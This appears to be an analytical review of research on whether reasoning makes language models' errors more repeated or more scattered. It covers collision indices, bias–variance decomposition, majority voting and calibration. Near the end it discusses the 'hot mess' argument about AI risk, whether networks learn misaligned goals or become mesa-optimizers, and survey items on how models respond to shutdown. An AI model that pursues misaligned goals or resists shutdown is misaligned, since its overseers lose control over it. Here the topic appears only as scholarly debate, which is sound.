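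Suppose each step of a chain has a 2% chance of a slip that the model never corrects. A 20-step chain then avoids such slips 67% of the time, but a 200-step chain avoids them less than 2% of the time. If different slips lead to different answers, nearly all the errors in the longer chains will be random. A misreading typically happens once, near the start, so its probability doesn't have to grow with the length of the chain.

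If the model corrects nine slips out of ten, the chance that a 200-step chain has no uncorrected slip goes back up to 67%. The tenfold reduction in slips only offsets the tenfold increase in length. Whether errors concentrate or scatter thus depends on whether correction keeps pace as chains get longer. Both predictions could be right, with search concentrating errors on tasks of moderate length and slips causing most errors on very long ones.

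Experiments can separate the two. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switches reasoning on and off in the same model and uses a collision index to measure how often its wrong answers match. Averaging over many samples is another test, since Hägele and colleagues note that it reduces random variation but leaves consistent errors in place. Other tests would look inside the chains or alter them:

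| Test | If search concentrates errors | If small deviations accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| Switch reasoning on and off in one model | Wrong answers match more often with reasoning | Wrong answers match less often with reasoning |
| Compare long and short chains for the same question | Long chains fail in fewer different ways | Long chains fail in more different ways |
| Average over many samples | Most of the error remains | Much of the error disappears |
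| Find the first mistake in each failed chain | Usually where the model interprets the question | Spread along the chain |
| Correct the stated reading early in the chain | Most failures disappear | Most failures remain |
| Plant a slip in the arithmetic | The model usually catches it | The slip usually reaches the answer |

If we compared only final answers, we would count much of the variation in the misread 24 puzzle as scatter, even though every run shares one misreading. Correcting the model's reading of the rule avoids this problem, because both 4 × 6 and (1 + 3) × 6 should then disappear. It wouldn't help in run C, where the model stated the rule correctly but made its error in the check. To detect that kind of error, we have to give the model candidates to judge and see which it accepts.

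## Errors with reasoning switched on and off

A reasoning model and an ordinary chatbot usually differ in size, training data and much else besides reasoning, so if one repeats its mistakes more than the other, it is hard to tell why. With Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, researchers can compare the same weights with and without reasoning, because a flag in the prompt switches thinking mode on or off.

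Althoubi used the flag to test two of these models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, with reasoning on and off. The questions, sampling settings and grader were the same in both modes. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times in each mode. The problems came from three mathematics benchmarks with open-ended answers (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) and two multiple-choice benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions with four options) and MMLU-Pro (academic questions with ten options). Althoubi also tested two reasoning models and two non-reasoning models from other families, for a total of 74,944 samples.

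With thinking switched off, the Qwen models still wrote out solutions averaging about 1,400 tokens per problem, compared with 6,300 with thinking on. The experiment therefore compares short written solutions with long ones, so it only indirectly tests the contrast between a learned mapping and a search.

### The collision index

To work out the collision index for one problem, count the model's wrong answers. If there are $m$ in total and answer $a$ accounts for $m_a$ of them, the index is

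$$C = \frac{1}{m(m-1)} \sum_a m_a(m_a-1).$$

The index is the probability that two of the wrong answers, picked at random, are identical. If the right answer is 17 and eight samples give 17 twice, 12 three times, 15 twice and 9 once, the six wrong answers form 15 pairs. Three pairs match on 12 and one on 15, so the index is 4/15, or about 0.27. It would be 0 if all six wrong answers differed and 1 if they were all the same.

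The index ignores correct answers, unlike error-incoherence, which divides up a model's total error. It also needs at least two wrong answers, so Althoubi averaged it over the problems that had them:

| Benchmark | 8B, thinking off | 8B, thinking on | 32B, thinking off | 32B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
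| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

Collisions rose in all ten comparisons, with a median rise of 0.133. If the reasoning flag made no difference, ten rises out of ten would happen about one time in a thousand. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the ten comparisons come from only two models in one family.

The errors were still far from fully systematic. Even with thinking on, two wrong answers to the same AIME problem matched only 19% to 26% of the time. The multiple-choice figures are higher partly because there are fewer possible wrong answers. Random choices among GPQA-Diamond's three wrong options would match a third of the time.

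### Checking that the problems are comparable

Thinking makes the models more accurate, so they make errors on different sets of problems with it on and off. On MATH-500, the 8B model gave at least two wrong answers on 25 problems with thinking on and on 117 with it off. The 25 may just be problems with one tempting wrong answer.

Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems where both modes produced at least two errors. Althoubi dropped one of the ten comparisons, AMC at 32B, because it had only seven such problems. That comparison also had the largest rise in the table. Collisions rose in all nine remaining comparisons, with a median rise of 0.124.

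The individual comparisons are imprecise. For the 8B model on MATH-500, the matched comparison uses 21 problems, and the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.075 to +0.238. Only three of the nine matched intervals listed exclude zero, though Althoubi counts four in the text. The evidence for an effect is that the changes all have the same sign.

In another of Althoubi's results, the 8B model gave 339 distinct answers on MATH-500 with thinking on and 522 with it off. This gap overstates any difference in how scattered the errors were. The counts include correct answers, and the model got about 96% of its 4,000 samples right with thinking on, which left roughly 171 wrong, compared with 622 with thinking off. With 3.6 times as many wrong samples, the count would have been higher with thinking off even if the errors were no more scattered.

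The other models give some support. On MATH-500, every reasoning model scored above 0.45, a threshold Althoubi had set in advance, and every model without reasoning scored below it. But on GPQA-Diamond, Google's Gemma-3-27B scored 0.722 without reasoning, higher than both of the Olmo reasoning models. Differences between model families can be as large as the effect of reasoning, so the comparison within each Qwen model matters most.

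### Fewer slips or more of the same mistake

The collision index can rise without any particular wrong answer becoming more common. In the example above, 12 came up three times in eight samples. Suppose that with thinking on, the model answers 17 five times and 12 three times. The index rises from 0.27 to 1 because the other wrong answers have disappeared, although 12 is as common as before.

We would expect this if checking catches slips but not misreadings. A more worrying possibility is that reasoning leads the model to 12, which it then gives in six of eight samples. The index would also be 1 in that case. The study's released records include the graded answer for every sample, so one could distinguish the two by comparing how often the most common wrong answer to each problem appears with reasoning on and off.

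A repeated answer may also not be a repeated mistake, as in the misread 24 puzzle. If the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly every time will appear to make a perfectly systematic error. Such cases make up a larger share of apparent errors as a model gets more accurate. The MATH-500 average includes only 25 problems, so a few such cases could raise the index noticeably.

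### Why majority voting hides the change

Majority voting works best when wrong answers differ from one another. If three of eight samples are right, the right answer wins when the other five all differ but loses when they all agree. Voting might therefore help less with reasoning switched on, if reasoning makes a model's wrong answers agree more often.

On MATH-500, voting over eight samples gave both the reasoning models and the others about a quarter of the possible improvement in accuracy. The raw gains averaged 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the others, but the reasoning models had much less room to improve because they were already right about 95% of the time or more on a single attempt. On the other four benchmarks taken together, the reasoning models gained the larger fraction of the possible improvement, 16% against 9%. Althoubi says that comparing the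 raw gains is invalid and that an earlier version of the paper made this mistake.

Thinking also reduces the number of problems on which the distribution of wrong answers can affect the vote. If most samples are right, the vote succeeds however the errors are distributed. Althoubi counted the problems where fewer than half the samples were right, including those with no correct samples, where no vote can succeed. Thinking cut the share of such problems from 36.9% to 13.6% on average, a factor of 2.7. The reduction ranged from a factor of 1.4 on GPQA-Diamond to 6.5 on AMC. Concentrated errors still make voting less useful on the hard problems that remain.

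A fairer test uses only problems where some samples, but fewer than half, were right. Voting found the right answer in 9.8% of these cases for reasoning models and 14.4% for non-reasoning models. The difference is in the expected direction, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10), since there were few such problems for the reasoning models.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) shows that a rise in average accuracy can hide harm from voting. On GPQA-Diamond, voting raised the overall accuracy of a small Qwen model from 34.2% to 36.9% and of a small Llama model from 27.3% to 31.3%. Yet it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the problems for the Qwen model and 65.7% for the Llama model. This can happen when a model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one.

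Althoubi suggests that this result occurs because reasoning concentrates errors. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen model was Qwen2.5-7B, which isn't a reasoning model. Even without long reasoning, its errors were concentrated enough to make voting fail.

### Self-consistent errors in ordinary models

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such errors directly. They call an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer and 15 further samples are all wrong and all mean the same thing. This test is strict, because a wrong answer that appears in 90% of samples would come up 15 times in a row only about 21% of the time.

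Among nine Qwen and Llama models tested on trivia and science questions, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A larger share of their errors was therefore systematic, although none of these models had been trained for long reasoning.

This suggests a simple alternative to search. Perhaps any improvement in a model, whether from more parameters or more thinking, removes scattered errors first and leaves the persistent ones. If so, search could still be why thinking improves accuracy, but the concentration of errors would not be evidence of search in particular. Althoubi's matched problems don't rule out this alternative, because the models can still be more accurate on those problems with thinking on.

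Self-consistent errors are hard to detect from a model's own samples. Tan and colleagues tested a detector that measures how much the sampled answers vary in meaning. They scored it by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer, where 0.5 is chance. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, the detector scored 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones.

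A second model may help catch self-consistent errors, because these errors often differ between models. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Most of these errors therefore probably don't come from a bad answer key or a question that misleads every model. Tan and colleagues leave the cause open, but suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training.

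Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found the same problem in a larger set of 265,000 samples. On GPQA-Diamond, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 often gave the same answer to a question in more than 80% of samples, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Some of this agreement arose because the model tended to choose options in certain positions in the list. Althoubi notes that shuffling the options in Ding's study cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%.

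Such a preference could still explain the effect of thinking, because it may depend on the text just before the answer, which thinking changes. Althoubi argues that it can't, since the weights and the question are the same in both modes. Shuffling the options in both modes would settle this for the multiple-choice benchmarks. The mathematics benchmarks don't have this problem because they have no options.

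### Confidence in wrong answers

A model can also become more certain of a wrong answer when it reasons first. *Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models of the 2024 generation, including GPT-4o, on more than 15,000 questions. In one condition the models gave only a letter, unlike the Qwen models with thinking off. In the other, they first reasoned through at least three steps. The models assigned a higher probability to their chosen option after reasoning, and the increase was larger for wrong answers than for right ones.

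The change persisted when Fu and colleagues looked only at questions where a model chose the same option both ways. On these, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew in all seven models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it went from 0.06 to 0.21. (Over all questions, the gap narrowed slightly in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.)

Fu and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model predicts its answer from its own argument as well as from the question. If the argument supports option B, then B becomes the likely next token, without any search. In one of their examples, the model listed slow heartbeat as a symptom of a severe allergic reaction, then correctly chose it as the option that is not a symptom, with about 10 percentage points more confidence than when it answered directly.

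*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that process images and text. When a model reasoned and answered again with its earlier answer still in its context, the probability of that answer rose to almost 1 after one round, but accuracy did not improve.

A model can be highly confident in each answer without giving the same answer every time. Suppose half of a model's chains end with answer B and half with answer C, both wrong, and each chain is 99% confident in its answer. The model looks confident in every run, but two runs agree only about half the time. Fu and colleagues measured confidence at the end of a chain, while the collision index measures agreement between chains.

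Results are more favourable to reasoning when models state their confidence in words or numbers. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets and found the reasoning models better calibrated in 33 of 36 cases. They credit this to exploring alternatives and backtracking, which let a model adjust its confidence as it reasons. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that stated confidence tracked accuracy more closely in reasoning models. But *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that confidence scores clustered around 93% to 95% whether the answers were right or wrong.

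A model's stated confidence may partly measure its willingness to commit to an answer, as well as the chance that the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence, then decide in a separate step whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. The median gap between the two, on the same scale as the detector scores above, was 0.16 in reasoning models and 0.13 in the others, and these gaps were not significantly different (p = 0.83). So the link between confidence and commitment doesn't depend on long reasoning. Kumaran also used the thinking switch on a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but took only one answer per question, so the experiment can't show whether errors repeat.

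### A chain that commits early

Early commitment to an answer might still help explain why errors concentrate. If a chain reaches an answer early and the rest of the chain only justifies it, the later steps are unlikely to change that answer.

Suppose that on a problem the model always gets wrong, its first guess is 12 in 50% of its chains, 15 in 30% and 9 in 20%. If every chain keeps its first guess, two chains agree 38% of the time. If 40% of chains later switch to other answers, all different, two chains agree only about 14% of the time. Sticking to the first guess raises the index considerably, even though the model compares no candidates. This happens only because the chains tend to start with the same guess, and the errors would scatter if every chain committed early to a different answer.

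Althoubi found weak evidence of commitment by fitting a formula that predicts from six signals whether an answer is correct. In the 8B model, a high probability on the answer's tokens raised the predicted chance of a correct answer with thinking off but lowered it with thinking on. Althoubi suggests that with thinking on, this probability mainly reflects how firmly the chain has already committed to an answer. But in the 32B model, a high probability lowered the predicted chance in both modes, and each result comes from a single fit with no error bars.

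A better test would be to cut the chains short and force an answer, as Scalena and colleagues did. If the early answers in different chains match as often as the final ones, early commitment is enough to explain the collisions. If the answers differ at first and converge only after the model has rejected some candidates, search becomes a more plausible explanation.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined 15,282 chains from 15 models and found that training models to think increased self-correction and hypothesis testing, but that other behaviours were more closely associated with correct answers. This is a correlation, and harder problems may prompt more self-correction. Still, it is a reason not to credit every effect of thinking to the search-like passages in the chains.

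### Narrowing by reinforcement learning

RLVR might also concentrate errors by reducing the number of approaches a model tries. The pass@$k$ results of Yue and colleagues suggested this, but pass@$k$ measures solved problems, not approaches. To compare approaches directly, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *BODHI*, collected correct solutions to 235 AIME problems from several leading models, grouped steps with the same meaning, and found where the solutions diverged.

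They then compared two models, each trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, with versions of the same models that had also gone through RLVR. Every model wrote 128 continuations of each of 200 partial solutions. After RLVR, Gemma-3-12B took about eight fewer distinct directions on average, and the share of continuations going in the most common direction rose by 7 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, the changes were about two directions and 3 points. The narrowing affected the mathematical approach as well as the wording.

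A narrower model may still be better at searching. Saha and colleagues also trained models on mazes. RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's average probability of turning back at a dead end from 0.7% to 15.4%, and the share of mazes it solved from 7.6% to 13.0%. But when the researchers blocked moves into walls, the model solved 62.6% of mazes before RLVR and only 39.2% after. RLVR had made it better at avoiding illegal moves and recovering from dead ends, but less likely to try different legal routes. The same training can therefore produce both narrowing and search, so the two are not always competing explanations.

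Saha and colleagues compared only correct solutions, so they did not measure whether wrong answers became more alike. Both versions of each model had also learned to reason at length, so the comparison isolates the effect of RLVR, not that of reasoning.

### What identical weights rule out

Althoubi uses the same set of weights in both modes, so model size, architecture and training data can't explain any difference in their errors. This also rules out the simplest version of the narrowing explanation, in which only one of the two models has gone through RLVR.

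The model may follow a narrower policy in thinking mode. The flag that switches thinking on is part of the text the network reads, so training can teach the model to explore more narrowly when the flag is on than when it is off. Training can also teach it to commit early in one mode but not the other. Thinking mode also produces about four and a half times as much text, and the extra serial steps could improve accuracy without any search.

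To isolate the effect of search, an experiment would have to leave thinking on and change only how the model backtracks. Cheng and colleagues' confidence signal could do this because it made models less likely to reconsider an answer. If suppressing backtracking scattered the errors again, lowering the collision index, that would be evidence that search concentrates them. If the index stayed the same, early commitment or a narrow policy would better explain the concentration.

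The result also needs replication. Althoubi's study is a single-author preprint, with one random seed and only one model family in the paired test. He discloses using AI assistance for parts of the design, interpretation and writing. To his credit, he wrote down sixteen predictions in advance and reports the five that did not fully hold.

The study is also limited because none of its benchmarks includes a controlled distribution shift. Althoubi calls four of them "out of domain" because he fitted his confidence signals on MATH-500, not because their problems differ from the models' training data in some known way. The study supports the claim that, on ordinary test questions, thinking concentrates errors. Testing whether it does so more on unfamiliar inputs would require running familiar and altered versions of the same problems, each with thinking on and off.

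## Errors as reasoning gets longer

Two studies of the same family of Qwen models have results that seem to conflict, but both can hold for the same model because the studies define consistency differently. Althoubi found that a model's wrong answers match more often when it thinks before answering. Hägele and colleagues, who used some of the same science questions, found that the longer a model reasons, the more its failures vary from one attempt to the next.

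### The hot mess theory

The study's idea comes from an essay by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher who later worked on the study. His "hot mess theory" is that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. People, for example, are the smartest animals, yet they change their goals and sabotage their own plans. He therefore doubted an assumption behind many arguments about AI risk, that a superintelligent machine would pursue one goal so relentlessly that even a slightly wrong goal would be disastrous.

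He tested this with a survey of fellow researchers. Four of them drew up a list of 60 entities, including machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, meaning roughly how well a single fixed goal explains what the entity does. None of them knew the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organizations and machine-learning models alike, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

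This is weak evidence, and he called it a pilot. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. They may also have mistaken simple behaviour for coherent behaviour, because simple behaviour is easier to understand. He suggests that a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but that it does more things people can't explain.

Critics added that an incoherent agent can still be dangerous, since a person is less single-minded than an amoeba but kills amoebas by cleaning a sink. Sohl-Dickstein partly concedes this. He treats an agent's effective capability as roughly its total capability times the share it applies coherently, so a tenfold gain in capability would easily outweigh a halving of coherence.

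### Bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues wanted a measurement instead of opinions. Suppose a question has four options and A is right. One can write the answer B as the list (0, 1, 0, 0) and average many answers from the same model. If $y$ is the right answer, $f$ one sampled answer and $\bar f$ the average, then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-f\|^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\|y-\bar f\|^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar f-f\|^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

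This is the Brier version of the decomposition. The bias measures how far the average answer is from the right one, and the variance measures how far individual answers are from the average. Suppose a question has four options and the right answer is A. If a model answers A half the time and B half the time, its average answer is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), and the squared bias and the variance are both 0.5. If it always answers B, the squared bias is 2 and the variance is 0.

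Error-incoherence is the variance's share of the error over a set of questions:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}.$$

It is 0.5 for the model that alternates between A and B, and 0 for the one that always answers B. The sums run over all the questions, so questions with large errors count for more.

For multiple-choice questions, the study mainly reports a version based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

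$$\mathbb{E}\,[-\ln f(\text{right answer})] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y\,\|\,\bar f) + \mathbb{E}\,[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,f)].$$

Here $\bar f$ is a geometric mean of the sampled distributions, rescaled to sum to 1. The two versions showed the same broad patterns.

Statisticians normally use this kind of decomposition to estimate how much a model would change if they retrained it. In this study the model stays fixed, and the variation comes from sampling its answers and, on some benchmarks, from changing the worked examples in the prompt.

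### Longer questions, longer attempts and larger budgets

The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The first three were frontier models in the summer of 2025, when the research took place. The tasks included GPQA and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Other tasks were to repair 500 software faults from SWE-bench Verified and to answer questions on safety-related attitudes, such as how the model would respond to a shutdown.

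Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 samples per question. On GPQA and MMLU, they drew three samples with each of ten random sets of worked examples. The frontier models gave a probability for every option instead of picking one, so their answers could reflect uncertainty. On SWE-bench, the researchers recorded which of the software's tests each repair passed, then split the error in those results into bias and variance.

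They first grouped the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. Error-incoherence rose with length for every model and every type of task. The larger Qwen3 models were more accurate than the smaller ones, but their error-incoherence was nearly the same and rose with length at nearly the same rate. On SWE-bench, where they measured length by the number of actions, o3-mini had the lowest error-incoherence on short tasks, but its error-incoherence rose the most steeply with length.

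Models reason longer about harder questions, and accuracy fell as reasoning length rose. One critic thought the result trivial, arguing that a model makes more mistakes of every kind on hard questions and that there is no reason to expect a consistent wrong aim to become stronger as questions get harder.

The researchers also compared attempts at the same question by splitting each question's samples at the median length. They found that error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half on both GPQA and SWE-bench, although average accuracy was similar. Question difficulty can't explain this, because both halves contain the same questions.

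It still doesn't show that length causes the variation, because nobody assigned the lengths at random. Another critic suggested that on many questions a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support more. The pattern would then come from the questions. A chain may also run long because something has gone wrong in it. A model that miscalculates, reaches a contradiction and starts over will write more than usual and may also end with an unusual answer.

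The study's closest thing to an experiment on length is its comparison of reasoning budgets, which the researchers set themselves. OpenAI's models could be set to low, medium or high effort, and Sonnet 4 to a limit of between 1,024 and about 16,000 tokens. Raising the budget improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This reduction was much smaller than the increase in error-incoherence from short to long attempts.

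Althoubi also deliberately changed how much a model reasons, by turning thinking on, and the errors again became more alike. So the evidence that longer reasoning scatters errors comes from comparing chains that happened to be long with ones that happened to be short. When researchers use a model's settings to make it reason more, its errors become, if anything, slightly more systematic.

Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger reasoning budget helps by improving backtracking and error correction, which would fit the idea of search, but the companies don't disclose how their budget settings work. They also counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" relative to the length of its reasoning. Writing "Wait" more often had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA and was associated with higher incoherence on MMLU. This is a crude test, since models often write "Wait" without changing anything.

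### Why both measures can rise together

The collision index looks only at wrong answers and asks how often two of them match. Error-incoherence also counts switching between a wrong answer and the right one. If a model gives one option per sample, is right with probability $p$ and has collision index $C$, its error-incoherence on that question under the Brier version works out as

$$I = \frac{1 + p - (1-p)\,C}{2}.$$

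With four options, this gives:

| | One wrong answer recurs ($C = 1$) | Errors spread evenly over three wrong answers ($C = 1/3$) |
|---|---|---|
| Right 50% of the time | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Right 10% of the time | 0.10 | 0.40 |

At a given accuracy, repeating the same error lowers incoherence. But incoherence also rises with accuracy. A model that is right half the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer has a collision index of 1 and an incoherence of 0.5. A model that is right 10% of the time and spreads its errors evenly has a collision index of 1/3 and an incoherence of 0.4. If thinking turned the second model into the first, Althoubi would correctly report that errors had become more concentrated, and Hägele and colleagues would correctly report that they had become more incoherent.

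The KL version gives the same ordering. It would be infinite for a model that assigns zero probability to the right answer, so the researchers add $10^{-12}$ to every probability. With that adjustment, the two models score about 0.95 and 0.73.

When only one wrong answer ever occurs, the Brier formula reduces to $I = p$. If a model misreads a question in one run out of ten, gives the same wrong answer each time it does, and is otherwise right, its error-incoherence is 0.9. That value classes its errors as almost entirely random, even though they are all identical. Error-incoherence reflects the fact that nobody can predict which runs will go wrong, but it doesn't measure whether those runs go wrong in the same way.

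Incoherence could therefore rise across questions without any scatter among wrong answers. For example, a model might always answer nine of ten short questions correctly and always give the same wrong answer to the tenth. Its incoherence would be 0. On ten long questions, it might answer each correctly half the time and give the same wrong answer to that question the other half, so its incoherence would be 0.5. Accuracy would drop from 90% to 50%, but the collision index would stay at 1.

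Something similar could explain the comparison of long and short attempts, where accuracy was similar only on average. For example, short attempts might always get one question right and another wrong, while long attempts get each right half the time. The study's data are public, so anyone could check by computing the collision index for each length group.

If a larger reasoning budget raises accuracy on a question and lowers incoherence, it must also raise $C$, because nothing else in the formula could lower $I$. The published figures are only a hint that larger budgets concentrated the wrong answers, because they pool many questions and the frontier models gave probabilities instead of single answers.

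### Forcing a model to keep thinking

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, made models reason for longer. Whenever a model generated the marker that ends its reasoning, they replaced it with "Wait". They used three small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs.

Accuracy rose with a little extra reasoning, then fell as the reasoning got much longer. On GSM-8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the smallest model got 82.2% right with its usual 385 tokens of reasoning, 87.3% with about 1,100 tokens, and 70.3% with about 16,000.

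After each "Wait", the researchers also sampled several answers from the chain so far and computed their entropy, which is 0 when one answer is certain and grows as probability spreads over more answers. The entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 by about 6,100 tokens. With natural logarithms, that is like going from 1.3 equally likely answers to 16.

Ghosal and colleagues argue that variance explains both the rise and the fall in accuracy. In their model, answers lie on a line and follow a bell curve with mean $\mu_\pi$ and variance $\sigma_\pi^2$. The reward is another bell curve, centred on the best answer $\mu_r$ with variance $\sigma_r^2$. If $d$ is the distance between the two means and $s^2$ is the sum of the two variances, the expected reward is

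$$\frac{1}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\;e^{-d^2/(2s^2)}.$$

If the model's typical answer is far from the best one, spreading its samples more widely at first puts more of them near the best answer. The expected reward peaks when the spread $s$ equals the distance $d$ between the typical answer and the best one. Beyond that point, fewer samples land near the best answer. On this view, the early gain comes from wider sampling and only looks like better reasoning.

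The analogy doesn't suit mathematics very well. A grader gives no credit for 18 when the answer is 17, and wrong answers don't cluster around the right one. The early gain could just as well come from the model catching some slips when told to wait. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes extra reasoning that is merely wasteful from extra reasoning that makes the answer worse.

The entropy figures measure how uncertain the answer is given a fixed chain. Like the confidence that Fu and colleagues measured, they don't show whether separate chains agree. The rise therefore shows that a chain's answer becomes less certain when the chain is repeatedly interrupted. As Hägele and colleagues point out, forced "Waits" may not resemble the overthinking that models do unprompted. When a small model is forced to continue for 16,000 tokens past the point where it would have stopped, its context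 probably also contains text unlike anything in its training data.

Ghosal and colleagues recommend using the tokens for several independent chains and taking a majority vote. On GSM-8K, this raised the smallest model's accuracy by about 10 points with 16,000 tokens, while using the same number of tokens on a single chain lowered it by 12. But voting works whenever the right answer is the most common one, so the gain doesn't show that the wrong answers differed from one another.

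### Rewriting the last quarter of a chain

More direct evidence on wrong answers comes from Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*. They cut each chain after three quarters of its tokens, had the model write the rest again, and checked whether it reached the same answer. They wanted to improve majority voting by giving more weight to answers that the model reached again.

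Right answers returned more often than wrong ones for all five reasoning models on all four benchmarks. The rates ranged from 45% to 96% for right answers and from 14% to 62% for wrong ones. These are the results for OpenAI's two open models:

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-20b, right answers | gpt-oss-20b, wrong answers | gpt-oss-120b, right answers | gpt-oss-120b, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 55% | 14% | 66% | 22% |
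| HMMT February 2026 | 78% | 30% | 88% | 48% |
| AIME 2025 | 88% | 43% | 96% | 62% |
| Brumo 2025 | 83% | 39% | 84% | 57% |

These figures make early commitment a less convincing explanation of repeated errors. If wrong answers were usually determined early in a chain, rewriting its last quarter would seldom change them. Yet in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, wrong answers recurred after the rewrite less than half the time. Scalena and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b usually settled on an answer well before the last quarter, but they had kept only chains in which reasoning improved the answer.

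When a model retries a problem and doesn't repeat its wrong answer, it may have reached the right answer or a different wrong one, and only the latter counts as scatter. We can partly separate the two. If each problem had only one possible wrong answer, a completely fresh attempt would repeat it as often as the model errs, and an attempt that keeps three quarters of the old chain should repeat it at least that often. Under that assumption, gpt-oss-120b's 22% repeat rate on FrontierScience-Olympiad would require it to be right on about 78% of its attempts at the problems it first got wrong. Its accuracy on the whole benchmark is only about 34%, so much of the change must be from one wrong answer to another. Althoubi's low collision rates on AIME, even with thinking on, also suggest that errors on hard open-ended problems are mostly varied.

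However, Iwase and colleagues computed these rates only on problems where a model had produced at least one right and one wrong answer. This leaves out the problems a model always gets wrong, where a shared misreading would be most likely to show up. The larger gpt-oss model also repeated its wrong answers more than the smaller one on every benchmark. Each model's rates came from its own set of problems, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they don't support the idea that more capable models make more erratic mistakes.

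### A network trained to imitate an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also looked at whether a network learns the right objective before it learns to pursue it reliably. They took a function shaped like a bowl,

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{\top}A\,(x-b),$$

where $x$ has four coordinates, $b$ is the bottom of the bowl, and $A$ makes it 50 times more steeply curved in some directions than in others. An ordinary optimization program walked downhill from random points in steps of fixed length. The researchers trained transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to read a position as a string of digits and predict the program's next step. The training data contained some 80 million steps.

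They then started each network at 4,096 points and let it take 2,048 steps from each, following its own predictions. They measured bias as the distance from the average end point to the bottom of the bowl, and variance as the spread of the end points around that average. Larger networks had less of both, but bias fell much faster than variance as size increased. The researchers conclude that networks learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to carry out long sequences of steps toward it.

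I would not read that much into it.

The networks always chose the most probable token, so a network that started twice from the same point would take the same walk and repeat every error. All of the errors are therefore systematic. The variance here is the spread across starting points, not across repeated attempts at one problem.

Averaging over starting points can also hide a consistent fault. Suppose a network always stops one unit short of the bottom, whichever side it comes from. Its end points form a ring around the bottom, and their average is the bottom itself. The measured bias is zero and all the error counts as variance, even though the network fails the same way every time.

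It is also unclear whether the networks learned an objective. Hägele and colleagues describe the setup as an attempt to train a mesa-optimizer, but a network can copy downhill steps without representing the height of the bowl or comparing possible steps. That would be amortized optimization, in which the original program did the optimizing.

The researchers claim more broadly that making a model behave like an optimizer takes considerable effort. They base this claim on treating a language model as a dynamical system, in which each state leads to the next according to some rule. Systems that optimize a fixed objective have "measure zero" among all such systems, meaning that a system picked at random would have zero probability of being one.

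*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that systems that write grammatical English also have measure zero. Training doesn't pick systems at random, and AI companies are working hard to build models that solve difficult problems over long periods. Defenders of the study answer that the need for this work supports its argument, because every useful property takes work, including having the right goal. That seems fair, but then the argument gives no reason to expect a model to acquire the right goal before it becomes good at pursuing goals.

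### From varied errors to misaligned goals

The LessWrong post accepts that incoherence rises with task length and objects mainly to the study's claims about larger models and future risks. For Qwen3, error-incoherence fell with model size on easy questions and rose on the hardest ones, though the researchers call the rise noisy. According to the post, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments, and the paper's abstract stressed the exceptions.

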